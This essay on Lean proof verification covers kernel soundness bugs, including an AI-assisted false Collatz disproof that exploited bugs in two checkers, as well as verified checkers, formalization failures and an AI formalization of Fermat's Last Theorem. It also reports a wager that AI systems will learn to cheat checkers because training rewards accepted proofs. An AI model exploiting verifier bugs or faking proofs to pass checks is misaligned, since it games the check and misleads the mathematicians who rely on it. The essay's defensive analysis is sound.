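Taylor uses autoformalization to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct. To explore the overall structure of a proof, Taylor uses "semi-autoformalization", in which a person guides the definitions and statements. An author learns more about the argument from semi-autoformalization, because the intermediate statements are the author's own.

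This is most useful in long papers. Taylor writes that a paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations usually divides into five or six largely separate parts, such as the linear theory and the energy estimates, which must fit together at the end. An author can formalize the main result of each part as a "checkpoint" before relying on it. Taylor finds that this makes it easier to take risks, because the author no longer has to worry about discovering a mistake in one part only after finishing the rest.

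How much of an argument such a check covers depends on how much of it the author insists on seeing in the code.

| What the author requires in the code | What Lean's acceptance shows |
|---|---|
| The final theorem | The theorem is true |
| The final theorem and the main lemmas | The lemmas are true as well |
| The same, with the theorem derived from those lemmas | The overall plan works |
| Every written step, in order | The written argument works, apart from marked additions |

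For instance, if OpenAI had required Lemma 8.6 exactly as its paper states it, the version with five extra derivatives would not have been enough.

The third row needs some care, because an AI system could prove all the lemmas and then prove the theorem without using them. An author can test for this by temporarily declaring the lemmas as axioms. Lean can then list the axioms that the theorem's proof relies on, including any of the lemmas it uses.

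Heegner would have had to require a proof, from Weber's weaker claim, of the lemma that every system with class number one gives a whole-number solution of y² = 2x(x³ + 1), and then a proof of the class number theorem from that lemma. Baker's method would have proved the theorem without meeting these requirements. A proof that met them would have answered the people at Boulder, who had doubted Heegner's method.

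## Can a proof assistant accept a false proof?

Lean's kernel is supposed to reject an invalid formal proof, even if the proof states the right theorem and follows the written argument line by line. In July 2026, however, a bug in the kernel caused it to accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers.

People who believe a theorem because Lean accepted it are trusting

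- the logic, which must not lead to a contradiction;
- the kernel's code, which must apply the rules of that logic without mistakes;
- the compiler, the hardware and the runtime (supporting code that handles such things as memory and very large numbers), which must carry out the kernel's code correctly;
- the display, which must show the reader the same statement that the kernel checked.

A mistake in the logic or the kernel can affect every theorem at once. Lean has a proposition called `False`, which should have no proof, and by the usual rules of logic everything follows from it:

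```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := False.elim h
```

Someone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can then prove the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, and 1 = 0. Lean's developers call a flaw that allows this a soundness bug.

### How Lean's logic relates to set theory

In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set theory of his day. He considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly when it is not. In his October 2026 account of Lean, Hales describes two remedies from later that decade. Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory rule out Russell's set. Type theory, which Russell introduced, gives every object a type and makes the paradox a grammatical error.

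Lean uses a type theory in which 3 has type `ℕ`, `ℕ` has type `Type`, `Type` has type `Type 1`, and so on without end. None of these has itself as its type.

Most mathematicians learn set theory instead, usually ZFC, which extends Zermelo's axioms. Hales points them to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner for "some reassurance" that the two approaches agree. Werner showed how to translate ZFC into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into ZFC with extra axioms for the existence of inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets built up below it form a small universe in which all of ZFC's axioms hold. Each level of Lean's tower requires a universe of this kind.

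Mario Carneiro later made the match more precise for Lean by showing that its type theory is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, show that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Robin's inequality can be written as such a statement, so a valid Lean proof of it guarantees that a proof exists in this set theory too.

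ZFC cannot prove that inaccessible cardinals exist (unless ZFC is itself inconsistent), but set theorists have studied them for about a century without finding a contradiction. A contradiction would have more serious consequences than a few bad Lean proofs. The logic is the least worrying item on the list. But these theorems are about Lean's logic as described on paper, so they don't rule out bugs in the kernel, the program that implements it.

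### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every whole number above 0 eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive computer searches have found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof, written with the help of AI and containing no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a version of nanoda, the main independent checker, that was a week out of date. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong.

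The bug was in the way the kernel handled nested inductive types. To define an inductive type, a Lean user lists the ways of building its members. The natural numbers are an example, since every natural number is either 0 or one more than another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside another type within its own definition:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
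```

A tree, for example, can be built from a list of smaller trees, starting with a node whose list is empty. To check this definition, the kernel replaces `List Tree` with a temporary type, checks the result and translates it back. In some unusual definitions, the replacement removed part of what the user had written before the kernel checked it. Errors in that part went undetected and could lead to a proof of `False`.

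An ordinary user would not have hit this bug by accident. Lean's outer layers check the same part and reject the bad definition, so it can reach the kernel only through a program that bypasses them. Some people suggested blocking the bypass. De Moura replied that nobody should have to trust the outer layers, and that someone determined to cheat could alter Lean's compiled files or its memory anyway. In his view, the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

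Nanoda checked the part that the kernel skipped, but the old version had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar's proof needed both bugs, because the kernel skipped an expression that the old nanoda checked but wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested instead that AI models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

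On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers posted a fix an hour later. They also made the kernel stricter about nested types in general. The public website that runs comparator now uses nanoda by default, and its maintainers check daily for nanoda updates.

*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kumar used the disproof as a stunt to help launch a company whose product relies on a rival checker, and that everyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could see it was a cheat. So the episode is good evidence that the kernel could accept a false proof, but weaker evidence that mathematicians would have believed one.

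### The other kernel bugs of that summer

Lean's developers found very few soundness bugs before 2026. Breitner reports a short spike that year in the number found, in Lean and other proof assistants, once AI models became good at finding them.

| Kernel bug | Found by | Did another check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the release of 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | yes, comparator |
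| The Collatz bug, reported on 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI | an updated nanoda did, the week-old one did not |
| Several more, fixed by 1 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with a security AI | yes, nanoda caught them all |

According to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026, comparator was safe from the bug that Hulin found. Exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and comparator keeps the two apart. Even without the bug, a program in that position could make Lean accept a bad proof in cruder ways.

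The developers then went looking for more, and de Moura published a second postmortem, on this bug hunt, on 24 August.

### Is too much in the kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Lean's design invites this kind of trouble. He wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) two days after Gopinathan's report. He said he was not gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and acknowledged that a monstrous new one might turn up the next day.

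Paulson objects to building inductive types into Lean's kernel. The kernels of HOL Light and Isabelle implement a little logic and not much else. Their developers defined inductive types and recursive functions on top of that logic and proved that they behave properly. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks, but a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction, because the small kernel still checks every step. Lean and Rocq build more of this into their kernels, and Paulson notes that several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from its treatment of recursive functions.

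Paulson also objects to storing whole proofs so that other programs can recheck them. He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker found a soundness error that a kernel had missed, and he compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, both the kernel and the independent checker missed the error.

De Moura's postmortem came out two days later, and the last row of the table is the best reply to Paulson. Nanoda rejected every bad proof that relied on the bugs Selsam had found. That answers the practical worry, since anyone running nanoda would have caught a cheat who used one of those bugs. But it does not quite meet Paulson's challenge, because by de Moura's account Selsam and an AI found the bugs by hunting for them, not by noticing that nanoda and the kernel disagreed about a proof submitted in earnest. De Moura's statement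 also covers only the bugs known by 1 August, before the second postmortem.

Paulson's argument about design is better supported. A smaller kernel has less room for bugs, and all three rows of the table concern a kernel that does a lot. For anyone whose main concern is soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a version of HOL Light with its own correctness proof. Kumar's company also uses Candle as its checker. This advice has a drawback for mathematicians, because Mathlib is in Lean and a theorem that takes five lines to state there may need a great deal of groundwork elsewhere.

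### When two checkers are as good as one

According to Lean's June 2026 slides, independent checkers are useful because disagreements between them expose bugs that no single checker would reveal alone. They give less protection if they make the same mistakes.

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in every 1,000 invalid proofs. If their errors are independent, both accept

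1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of the invalid proofs. But the second number in the product should really be the chance that one checker errs on a proof that has already fooled the other. Suppose the programmer of one checker copied part of the other's code, and half of the errors come from the copied part. Then that chance is at least ½, and the two checkers together accept about 1 invalid proof in 2,000. The extra checker has barely helped.

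In the Collatz case, Carneiro's checker, Lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel. Lean4lean is a separate program in a different language, but its code for inductive types is a translation of the official kernel's. A reader who ran both would have seen both accept the proof because of that bug.

A deliberate search does more damage than shared code. Even if the checkers' errors are fully independent, someone who tries a million different invalid proofs has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past both, since 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63. A skilled attacker would instead read the code of both checkers, find one bug in each and build a proof that uses both bugs, as Kumar's disproof did. Both checkers would accept that proof every time, however rarely either bug matters in ordinary work.

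More checkers still help against a search, because the attacker needs an unrepaired bug in every one at once. Breitner counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers. But a checker protects only readers who run it, and in July it mattered a good deal whether the checkers were up to date.

### What the verified checkers prove

Con-leche, one of the programs that accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof in November, offers a different kind of protection because it has itself been proven free of soundness bugs. Claude wrote both the program and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls it the first checker for Lean that is written in Lean and proven consistent.

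The consistency proof interprets Lean's expressions in set theory, following a model that Carneiro worked out. A type stands for a set, and the type's members stand for elements of that set. In Lean a proposition is a type whose members are its proofs, so a proposition that has a proof stands for a nonempty set. `False` stands for the empty set. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts fits this model. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would have to stand for an element of the empty set.

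Breitner had first tried to justify each proof separately. On 30 July he set Claude to work on a checker that would justify each of its steps with a small argument in set theory. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical. Con-leche avoids this slowdown because its consistency proof covers every possible input in advance. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

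The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. In Carneiro's work, this is ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Proving in Lean, with no extra assumptions, that a checker for the whole of Lean's logic never accepts `False` would amount to proving in Lean that Lean's logic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

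Relying on con-leche's soundness proof is also circular. The official kernel checked that proof, and bugs in the official kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. If the kernel wrongly accepted the proof, con-leche might be unsound.

The circularity is less serious than it sounds, because con-leche could accept a proof of `False` only if it had a bug and the official kernel had also missed an error in its consistency proof. The kernel bugs in de Moura's first postmortem affect only proofs that bypass Lean's outer layers to feed the kernel a malformed definition. A good-faith proof about con-leche would not need to do that, and readers can search the code for it. They can also recheck the consistency proof with nanoda. Checking it with con-leche would add little, since a faulty checker might well approve a faulty proof of its own soundness. The cleanest way to remove the circularity would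 be to redo the proof in a system with a different kernel and logic, such as HOL4.

Carneiro has been working for years on a similar proof for lean4lean. In July it did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was, and de Moura thinks finishing it would have exposed the bug. By October he expected it to be complete within a few months. A complete proof would be especially useful because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely.

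### The computer and the screen

Con-leche's proof is about its source code. A compiler has to turn that code into processor instructions, which rely on Lean's runtime, so a bug in the compiler or the runtime could still produce a wrong answer.

Such bugs exist. Gopinathan's April 2026 post *who watches the watchers* describes tests of a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The tests found a memory bug in Lean's runtime, which proofs about programs assume is correct. In September the security company Trail of Bits found a fault in the low-level code that Lean uses to cut up text. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor displaying blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, though it was not a soundness bug in the kernel.

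To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, faithfully carries out con-leche's algorithm. De Moura's argument for running both is that the Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to contain the same bug. Their independence is better founded than in the Collatz case, because the algorithm they share already has a proof and they differ in the unproved parts. Readers who run both still have to trust the set theory, the operating system, the processor and Aeneas's account of what Rust code means.

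Since October, Lean has included a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command also runs a version of the official kernel designed to stop if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas an ordinary program might continue and give a wrong answer.

None of this helps if the way Lean displays a theorem leads the reader to misread it. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Since 1 times 0 is 0, the proof is valid and the kernel correctly accepts it. Lean's standard commands for inspecting a theorem still display `1 + 0 = 0`, and the list of axioms looks normal. Comparator catches the trick because the plus sign in a trusted challenge file means addition.

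### How the risk compares with refereeing

Reliable error rates do not seem to exist for kernels or for referees, so the comparison has to rest on cases.

Referees and other expert readers miss errors in proofs offered in good faith, as they did with Hales's published proof and Scholze's flawed proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture. Kumar and Trail of Bits, by contrast, built the false Lean proofs of 2026 deliberately to exploit a bug, and neither proof fooled experts for long. When people or AI systems formalize a proof without trying to cheat, the kernel is therefore probably far less likely to accept a false proof than referees are to overlook a mistake in a long paper.

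An AI system searching for a way to cheat is a harder case, and informed people disagree about it. The LessWrong post announces a $256 bet between a security specialist and a programmer who writes and reviews code for Mathlib. The security specialist will win if, within a year, an AI-generated proof of some significant result passes comparator and experienced Lean users then need at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. The flaw could be a bug or a misleading formal statement. The security specialist expects AI systems to learn to cheat because their training rewards them for getting proofs accepted. The Mathlib programmer also expects more soundness bugs but thinks that exploits are brittle. In the Collatz case, anyone who wrote out the bad definition as ordinary Lean code and read it back in would have got an error message. He still worries about a small exploit hidden in a very large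 proof, and some proofs now run to tens of millions of lines.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls that trust "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He says he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to most of the results mathematicians accept from journals.

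A kernel's reliability is easier to test than a referee's. If someone finds a bug in the kernel, its developers can fix it and everyone can run the old proofs again, which takes a few minutes for the whole of Mathlib. Nobody can rerun a referee's old review in this way. But a kernel bug casts doubt on every theorem in the library until the rerun is finished, whereas a referee's mistake usually affects only one paper.

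The kernel is rarely the best place to look for problems when deciding whether to trust a particular Lean proof. For example, the code for some of OpenAI's October papers left out the main theorem, and no checker, verified or not, would have detected the omission.

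## Can a correct proof still fail to get through?

A kernel bug can make Lean accept an invalid proof, but far more often Lean rejects an author's proof of a true theorem, or the author runs out of time or money before there is anything to check.

It takes very little to make Lean refuse a true theorem. If x is greater than 2, then x² is greater than 4. Here is a one-step attempt to prove it:

```lean
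example (x : ℝ) (h : x > 2) : x^2 > 4 := by linarith
```

The tactic `linarith` adds multiples of known inequalities together but does not multiply one inequality by another, so it treats x² as a number unrelated to x. Lean reports that `linarith` failed to find a contradiction. The proof succeeds with `nlinarith`, a related tactic that also tries products.

With a 5 in place of the 4, the claim is false, because 2.1² is only 4.41, but Lean reports the same failure. The message means only that one tactic failed on one text, so an author has to check whether the claim is true some other way, for example by trying x = 2.1.

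The formalization of a research paper can fail because the author skipped a detail, Mathlib lacks the required background, the computer ran out of memory, or the argument is wrong. Only a wrong argument counts against the written proof, but an outsider may not be able to tell which of these caused the failure.

### Reading "no verdict" as "wrong"

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journal receives 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are correct. Its referees reject 40 of the correct proofs (20%) and accept 40 of the 800 wrong ones (5%). The journal then tries formalization instead. This succeeds for 120 of the correct proofs (60%) and none of the wrong ones, leaving the other 80 correct proofs without a verdict.

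| Procedure | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Correct, no verdict | Wrong, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referees only | 160 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Formalization, with no verdict read as rejection | 120 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Formalization, with no verdict left open | 120 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Formalization, then referees for the rest | 184 | 16 | 0 | 40 |

With the same software and the same results, false rejections double from 40 to 80 if the editor rejects the papers whose formalization failed, and fall to zero if the editor leaves those papers undecided.

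Leaving 80 correct papers open keeps their authors waiting. The editor could send every unformalized paper to the referees, who would accept 64 of the 80 correct ones and reject 16. That assumes the referees judge these papers as accurately as any others, which is doubtful, because a proof that is hard to formalize may also be hard to read.

A failed formalization is still some evidence of error. Of the 880 papers that nobody could formalize, 80 are correct, so a failure lowers the chance that a paper is correct from 20% to about 9%. If formalization succeeded for 95% of correct proofs, 10 of the 810 papers that failed would be correct, or about 1%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely those people, with that budget and library, were to succeed in formalizing a correct proof.

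### Fermat's Last Theorem as a test case

When a formalization stalls, it is usually hard to tell why, because the theorem is in doubt. Fermat's Last Theorem is an exception. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a gap two months into the checking, and Wiles and Richard Taylor closed it in time for publication in 1995. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard puts his own confidence in the proof at 99.9% and most number theorists' at 100%. Any difficulty in formalizing it was therefore almost certainly not due to an error in the proof.

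Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c and a prime p of at least 5. This solution can be used to define the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Wiles's argument shows that the curve comes from a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that a simpler modular form of a particular kind must also exist. No form of that kind exists, so the original equation has no such solution.

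Buzzard received £1 million to spend five years on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and promised only to reduce it to results known by the 1980s. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic had Claude formalize the whole proof in 11 days. The code follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Buzzard reads it as covering prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier formal proof handles the smaller ones.

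Claude's first attempts to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the AI agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that maps which statements depend on which. The theorem was the same throughout, so the early failures reflected how the agents kept track of their work and gave no reason to doubt Wiles's proof.

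The successful run met obstacles too, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records many of them.

| What stood in the way | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A name with two meanings | Mathlib uses `Gamma` for a function and for a family of groups | write the full name |
| A false intermediate statement | agents found one on the ninth day | correct it, then prove the branch that relied on it |
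| Missing background | Mathlib lacked modular curves, Néron models and much else | build them |
| Lean's limits on computing work | about 11,700 files set their own limits | raise the limit, in some files to 2,000 times the default |
| Too little memory | Buzzard's own computer could not compile the code | borrow a larger one |
| A software update | three versions of Lean later, 5,672 proof files no longer worked as they stood | repair each one |

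The agents introduced these errors by writing statements that were slightly too strong, and none of the errors was in Wiles's proof. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after reasoning about a case without computing it. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample. Because the lemma was false, nobody could have proved it, however long they worked.

The files that failed after the software update had passed before it. The mathematics had not changed, but new versions of Lean and Mathlib treated some of the old text differently. If old code gives an error in a current version of Lean, that does not mean the proof contains a mistake. Running the code with the version its author used avoids the problem.

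A theorem marked as proved on Prove2Me still needed further checks. The platform compiles each proof separately, against only the statements of the results it uses. When it marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on 17 August, a Claude agent advised colleagues to call it "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after that. Comparator and nanoda later accepted the result.

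### Valid steps that a checker declines

A checker can decline a correct proof, as older versions of con-leche did with the Riemann hypothesis proof. Carneiro has shown that no program can decide, for every pair of Lean expressions, whether Lean's rules make them equal. Every checker must therefore decline some valid steps or risk running forever. Authors rarely notice, because they can usually insert an intermediate step that the checker accepts.

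Extra caution can make a checker safer but slower. The set-theory checker that Breitner abandoned could simplify a function applied to an argument only after showing that the argument belonged to the function's domain. It often could not recover this from what it had already established, so it checked again. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax".

### Which costs has AI cut, and which has it added?

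AI has cut the time it takes to write a formal proof. Flyspeck took 20 work-years. Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, including background material that a human team would have had to wait for or spend years building. It used about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text a language model writes, and Buzzard wonders whether that cost more than his £1 million. Individuals can do smaller jobs. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

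Rechecking a proof now takes more time and computing power. A clean build of the Fermat code takes almost six hours on 96 cores with 512 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard says it takes nearly 20 times as long as building Mathlib. Few mathematicians have a machine that powerful, so most must rent one or trust someone who has one.

AI has also produced code that people find hard to reuse. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude lists the faults of its own proof. The code has no comments. About two in five of the theorem statements in its proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and more than 300 files declare the same basic lemma. Famous theorems used in the proof, such as Ribet's, appear only in the special cases that the argument needs.

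This matters because the next author's proof may also need modular curves. Anthropic's code contains a version of them, but Mathlib does not accept code in that form. Mathlib's reviewers already had more than 2,600 proposed additions waiting in mid-2026, and they require contributors to understand everything an AI system has written for them. Mathlib can therefore still lack a piece of mathematics after an AI system has formalized it. The next AI system can write it again or build on Anthropic's files, and Buzzard thinks such code is now robust enough to build on.

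### Methods that nobody has defined yet

More computing does not help when an argument relies on a concept that has no agreed definition. Mathematicians used infinitesimals for almost three centuries before the concept had one. Heegner's proof was unfamiliar but did not have this problem, because Weber's textbook defined every object in it.

In the late 17th century, Gottfried Leibniz calculated slopes with infinitely small quantities. To find the slope of x², he would increase x by a tiny amount d and compute

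((x + d)² − x²)/d = 2x + d.

He then dropped the d to get 2x, which is correct. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that d cannot be zero, because the calculation divides by it, but must be zero, because the answer leaves it out.

Suppose someone had tried to formalize this with the real numbers. An infinitesimal would be a real number above 0 but below 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. There is no such number, so assuming one proves anything:

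```lean
theorem anything_goes (d : ℝ) (pos : d > 0)
    (small : ∀ n : ℕ, d < 1 / (n + 1)) : 1 = 0 := by
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := exists_nat_one_div_lt pos
  exact absurd (small n) (not_lt.mpr hn.le)
```

The `obtain` line uses a theorem from Mathlib to find a fraction 1/(n + 1) smaller than d, and the last line uses this fraction to contradict the assumption `small`. The kernel is right to accept the proof. But the contradiction depends on d being a real number, so the proof doesn't show that Leibniz's method was worthless.

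In the early 1960s Abraham Robinson gave a definition that works. He extended the real numbers to the hyperreal numbers, each of which can be represented by an infinite list of real numbers. Two lists represent the same number if they agree at almost all positions, in a sense that Robinson's construction makes precise. The list 1, ½, ⅓, … represents an infinitesimal. It is above 0 at every position and, for example, below 1/100 at every position after the hundredth. Leibniz's calculation works with this number as d. One rounds 2x + d to the nearest real number, 2x, instead of pretending that d is zero. Mathlib now includes the hyperreal numbers, so Lean can check the argument.

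Before Robinson, a proof assistant could not have checked Leibniz's argument as he meant it. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had justified the theorems, but with different proofs that used limits.

The choice of definition can also decide whether an old theorem is true. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy stated that if continuous functions add up to a convergent series, the sum is continuous. For the real numbers this is false. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that

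sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

converges everywhere but jumps at x = π. Some historians argue that Cauchy meant the series to converge at points infinitely close to the real numbers as well, and under that stronger condition his theorem is correct. Lean can check either version, but it cannot tell anyone which one Cauchy had in mind.

### Carrying a stronger axiom as a hypothesis

Other unusual methods have clear definitions but depend on an axiom that some mathematicians don't accept. This need not stop a formalization. The author can make the axiom a hypothesis of the theorem, which looks like this in outline:

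```lean
theorem result (h : StrongAxiom) : Conclusion := ...
```

A theorem can take an extra axiom as a hypothesis, and the kernel then checks that the conclusion follows from it. Readers who accept the axiom can use the conclusion, and others can see what it depends on. This is safer than declaring a new axiom in Lean, because the hypothesis stays visible in the theorem's statement and affects no other theorem.

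In 1964 Erdős proved a result that depends on the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove this hypothesis. Erdős considered collections of functions, each given everywhere by a power series, that produce only countably many different values at each point. (A collection is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.) He proved that every such collection is countable if the continuum hypothesis is false, and that some are uncountable if it is true. A formalizer can prove both halves of this result without assuming either the hypothesis or its negation.

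The same method can isolate a disputed step, such as Weber's claim in Heegner's proof. An author can assume the doubtful lemma as a hypothesis and formalize the rest, which narrows the disagreement to that lemma.

### The abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture combines almost all of these difficulties. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a + b = c with no common factor. If r is the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c, then r is usually larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so r = 210. Sometimes r is smaller than c, as with 3 + 125 = 128, where r = 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture states that for any power above 1, however close to 1, c exceeds that power of r in only finitely many cases.

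Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted the proof in 2012 in four long papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported that the proof breaks down at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. A journal run by his own institute published the papers in 2021, but this persuaded few doubters. Fumiharu Kato, a mathematician sympathetic to the theory, estimated that fewer than 10 people in the world know it well, according to Scientific American (2023).

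Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the idea. Take two copies of a number system and match each number in one with its Nth power in the other. This respects multiplication, since (2 × 3)² = 2² × 3², but not addition, since (2 + 3)² is 25 and 2² + 3² is 13. Raising a number to the Nth power multiplies its logarithm, here called its height h, by N. IUT is supposed to show that the height nevertheless stays the same up to a small error E. If so, Nh ≤ h + E, and therefore

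h ≤ E/(N − 1).

If N = 10 and E = 18, for example, the height would be at most 2. A proof of the abc conjecture needs a bound of this kind.

The critics deny that one can compare the two copies in this way. In the comments under Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, agrees that a contradiction appears as soon as one removes the labels that keep the copies apart. He compares the theory to splitting a faulty line of code between two computers so that neither reports an error. Mochizuki has denounced Boyd's account.

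Formalization looks well suited to this dispute, because Lean users must write out every identification between the copies. In the same comments, the mathematician Timothy Chow argues that a completed formal proof of abc would settle the main controversy instantly, but that a failed attempt would not, because Mochizuki could always blame the formalizers or Lean. Chow thinks only a formal disproof of the conjecture could refute Mochizuki, and doubts that anyone believes one exists.

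Chow is right about logical refutation, but failures can still be informative. He himself suggests that if someone spent millions of dollars on an attempt that produced nothing, even outsiders would draw the obvious conclusion. In the journal example, raising the success rate for correct proofs from 60% to 95% cut the chance that a failed paper was correct from 9% to 1%. Failure would move opinion in the same way if the attempt were well funded and had Mochizuki's full cooperation, but not if it were a half-hearted effort by his critics.

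Two efforts are under way. One is Project LANA, which aims to verify IUT theory by computer. ZEN University in Japan runs the project and announced it publicly in March 2026, with partners in Utrecht and Alberta. The project published an interim report on 17 July, which ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes. Many members cannot see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, and they find no clear explanation of why two calculations of the same volume should be "tautologically equivalent". Scholze and Stix located the trouble at the same step. The project suspends judgment, because the difficulty might be a gap in the proof or in its members' understanding.

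Mochizuki's own group is working on that step too. Chow had seen no sign of interest from Mochizuki's side, but Mochizuki's April 2026 report describes "skeletal" Lean code for the last part of the step. He values Lean mainly as a way to communicate the argument, whose logic he considers simple. The code is not ready for release, so outsiders cannot see what it assumes. It starts from what he calls "Theorem 3.11.5", which is not in the original papers and covers part of what the corollary's proof had to establish. Even if the code compiles, it will show only that the corollary follows from this new theorem, and critics can reasonably ask for a proof of the theorem itself.

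Definitions are also a problem. A Lean expert told Mochizuki to begin with the basic ones. For IUT, that means defining exactly what counts as an "algorithm" that builds one kind of mathematical object from another. Mochizuki first thought this would require formalizing set theory inside Lean, then concluded that Lean's ordinary tools should be enough for the early stages.

| If the formalization… | the abc conjecture is | and Mochizuki's written proof |
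|---|---|---|
| stalls | no more or less settled than before | has no verdict |
| fails at a step that both sides agree is translated faithfully | no more or less settled than before | has a gap there, which someone may yet repair |
| succeeds by Mochizuki's route | true | is right at least in outline |
| succeeds by another route | true | still has no verdict |

In the last case, Mochizuki would be in the same position as Heegner after Baker's proof. His theorem would be true, but the dispute over Corollary 3.12 could continue.

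### Should journals require formal proofs?

The case for requiring formal proofs starts with the workload of checking them by hand. Buzzard notes in *Where is mathematics going?* that papers of 100 or even 200 pages are common in his field, and that unpaid referees do not see checking every detail as their job. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues argue in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that proofs now stretch the limits of what people can comprehend. AI systems add to the number of proofs to check. Anthropic expects that formal proofs alongside readable papers will become common and may be the only way to keep up, but it does not think they should replace the readable papers.

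Buzzard sees a further benefit in requiring formalization. Some papers in his field rely on results that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down, and a proof that uses such a result can't be fully formalized until somebody fills the gap. The requirement would therefore expose gaps that referees now let pass, including some in papers whose theorems are true.

Avigad and colleagues, who include Buzzard, worry about formalizing everything in a hurry. They argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it, and that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI on Maryna Viazovska's theorem on sphere packing in higher dimensions, which another team was already formalizing. That team found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than starting again, and threw it away.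 Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either. They fear that a failed mass effort would waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make it hard to try again.

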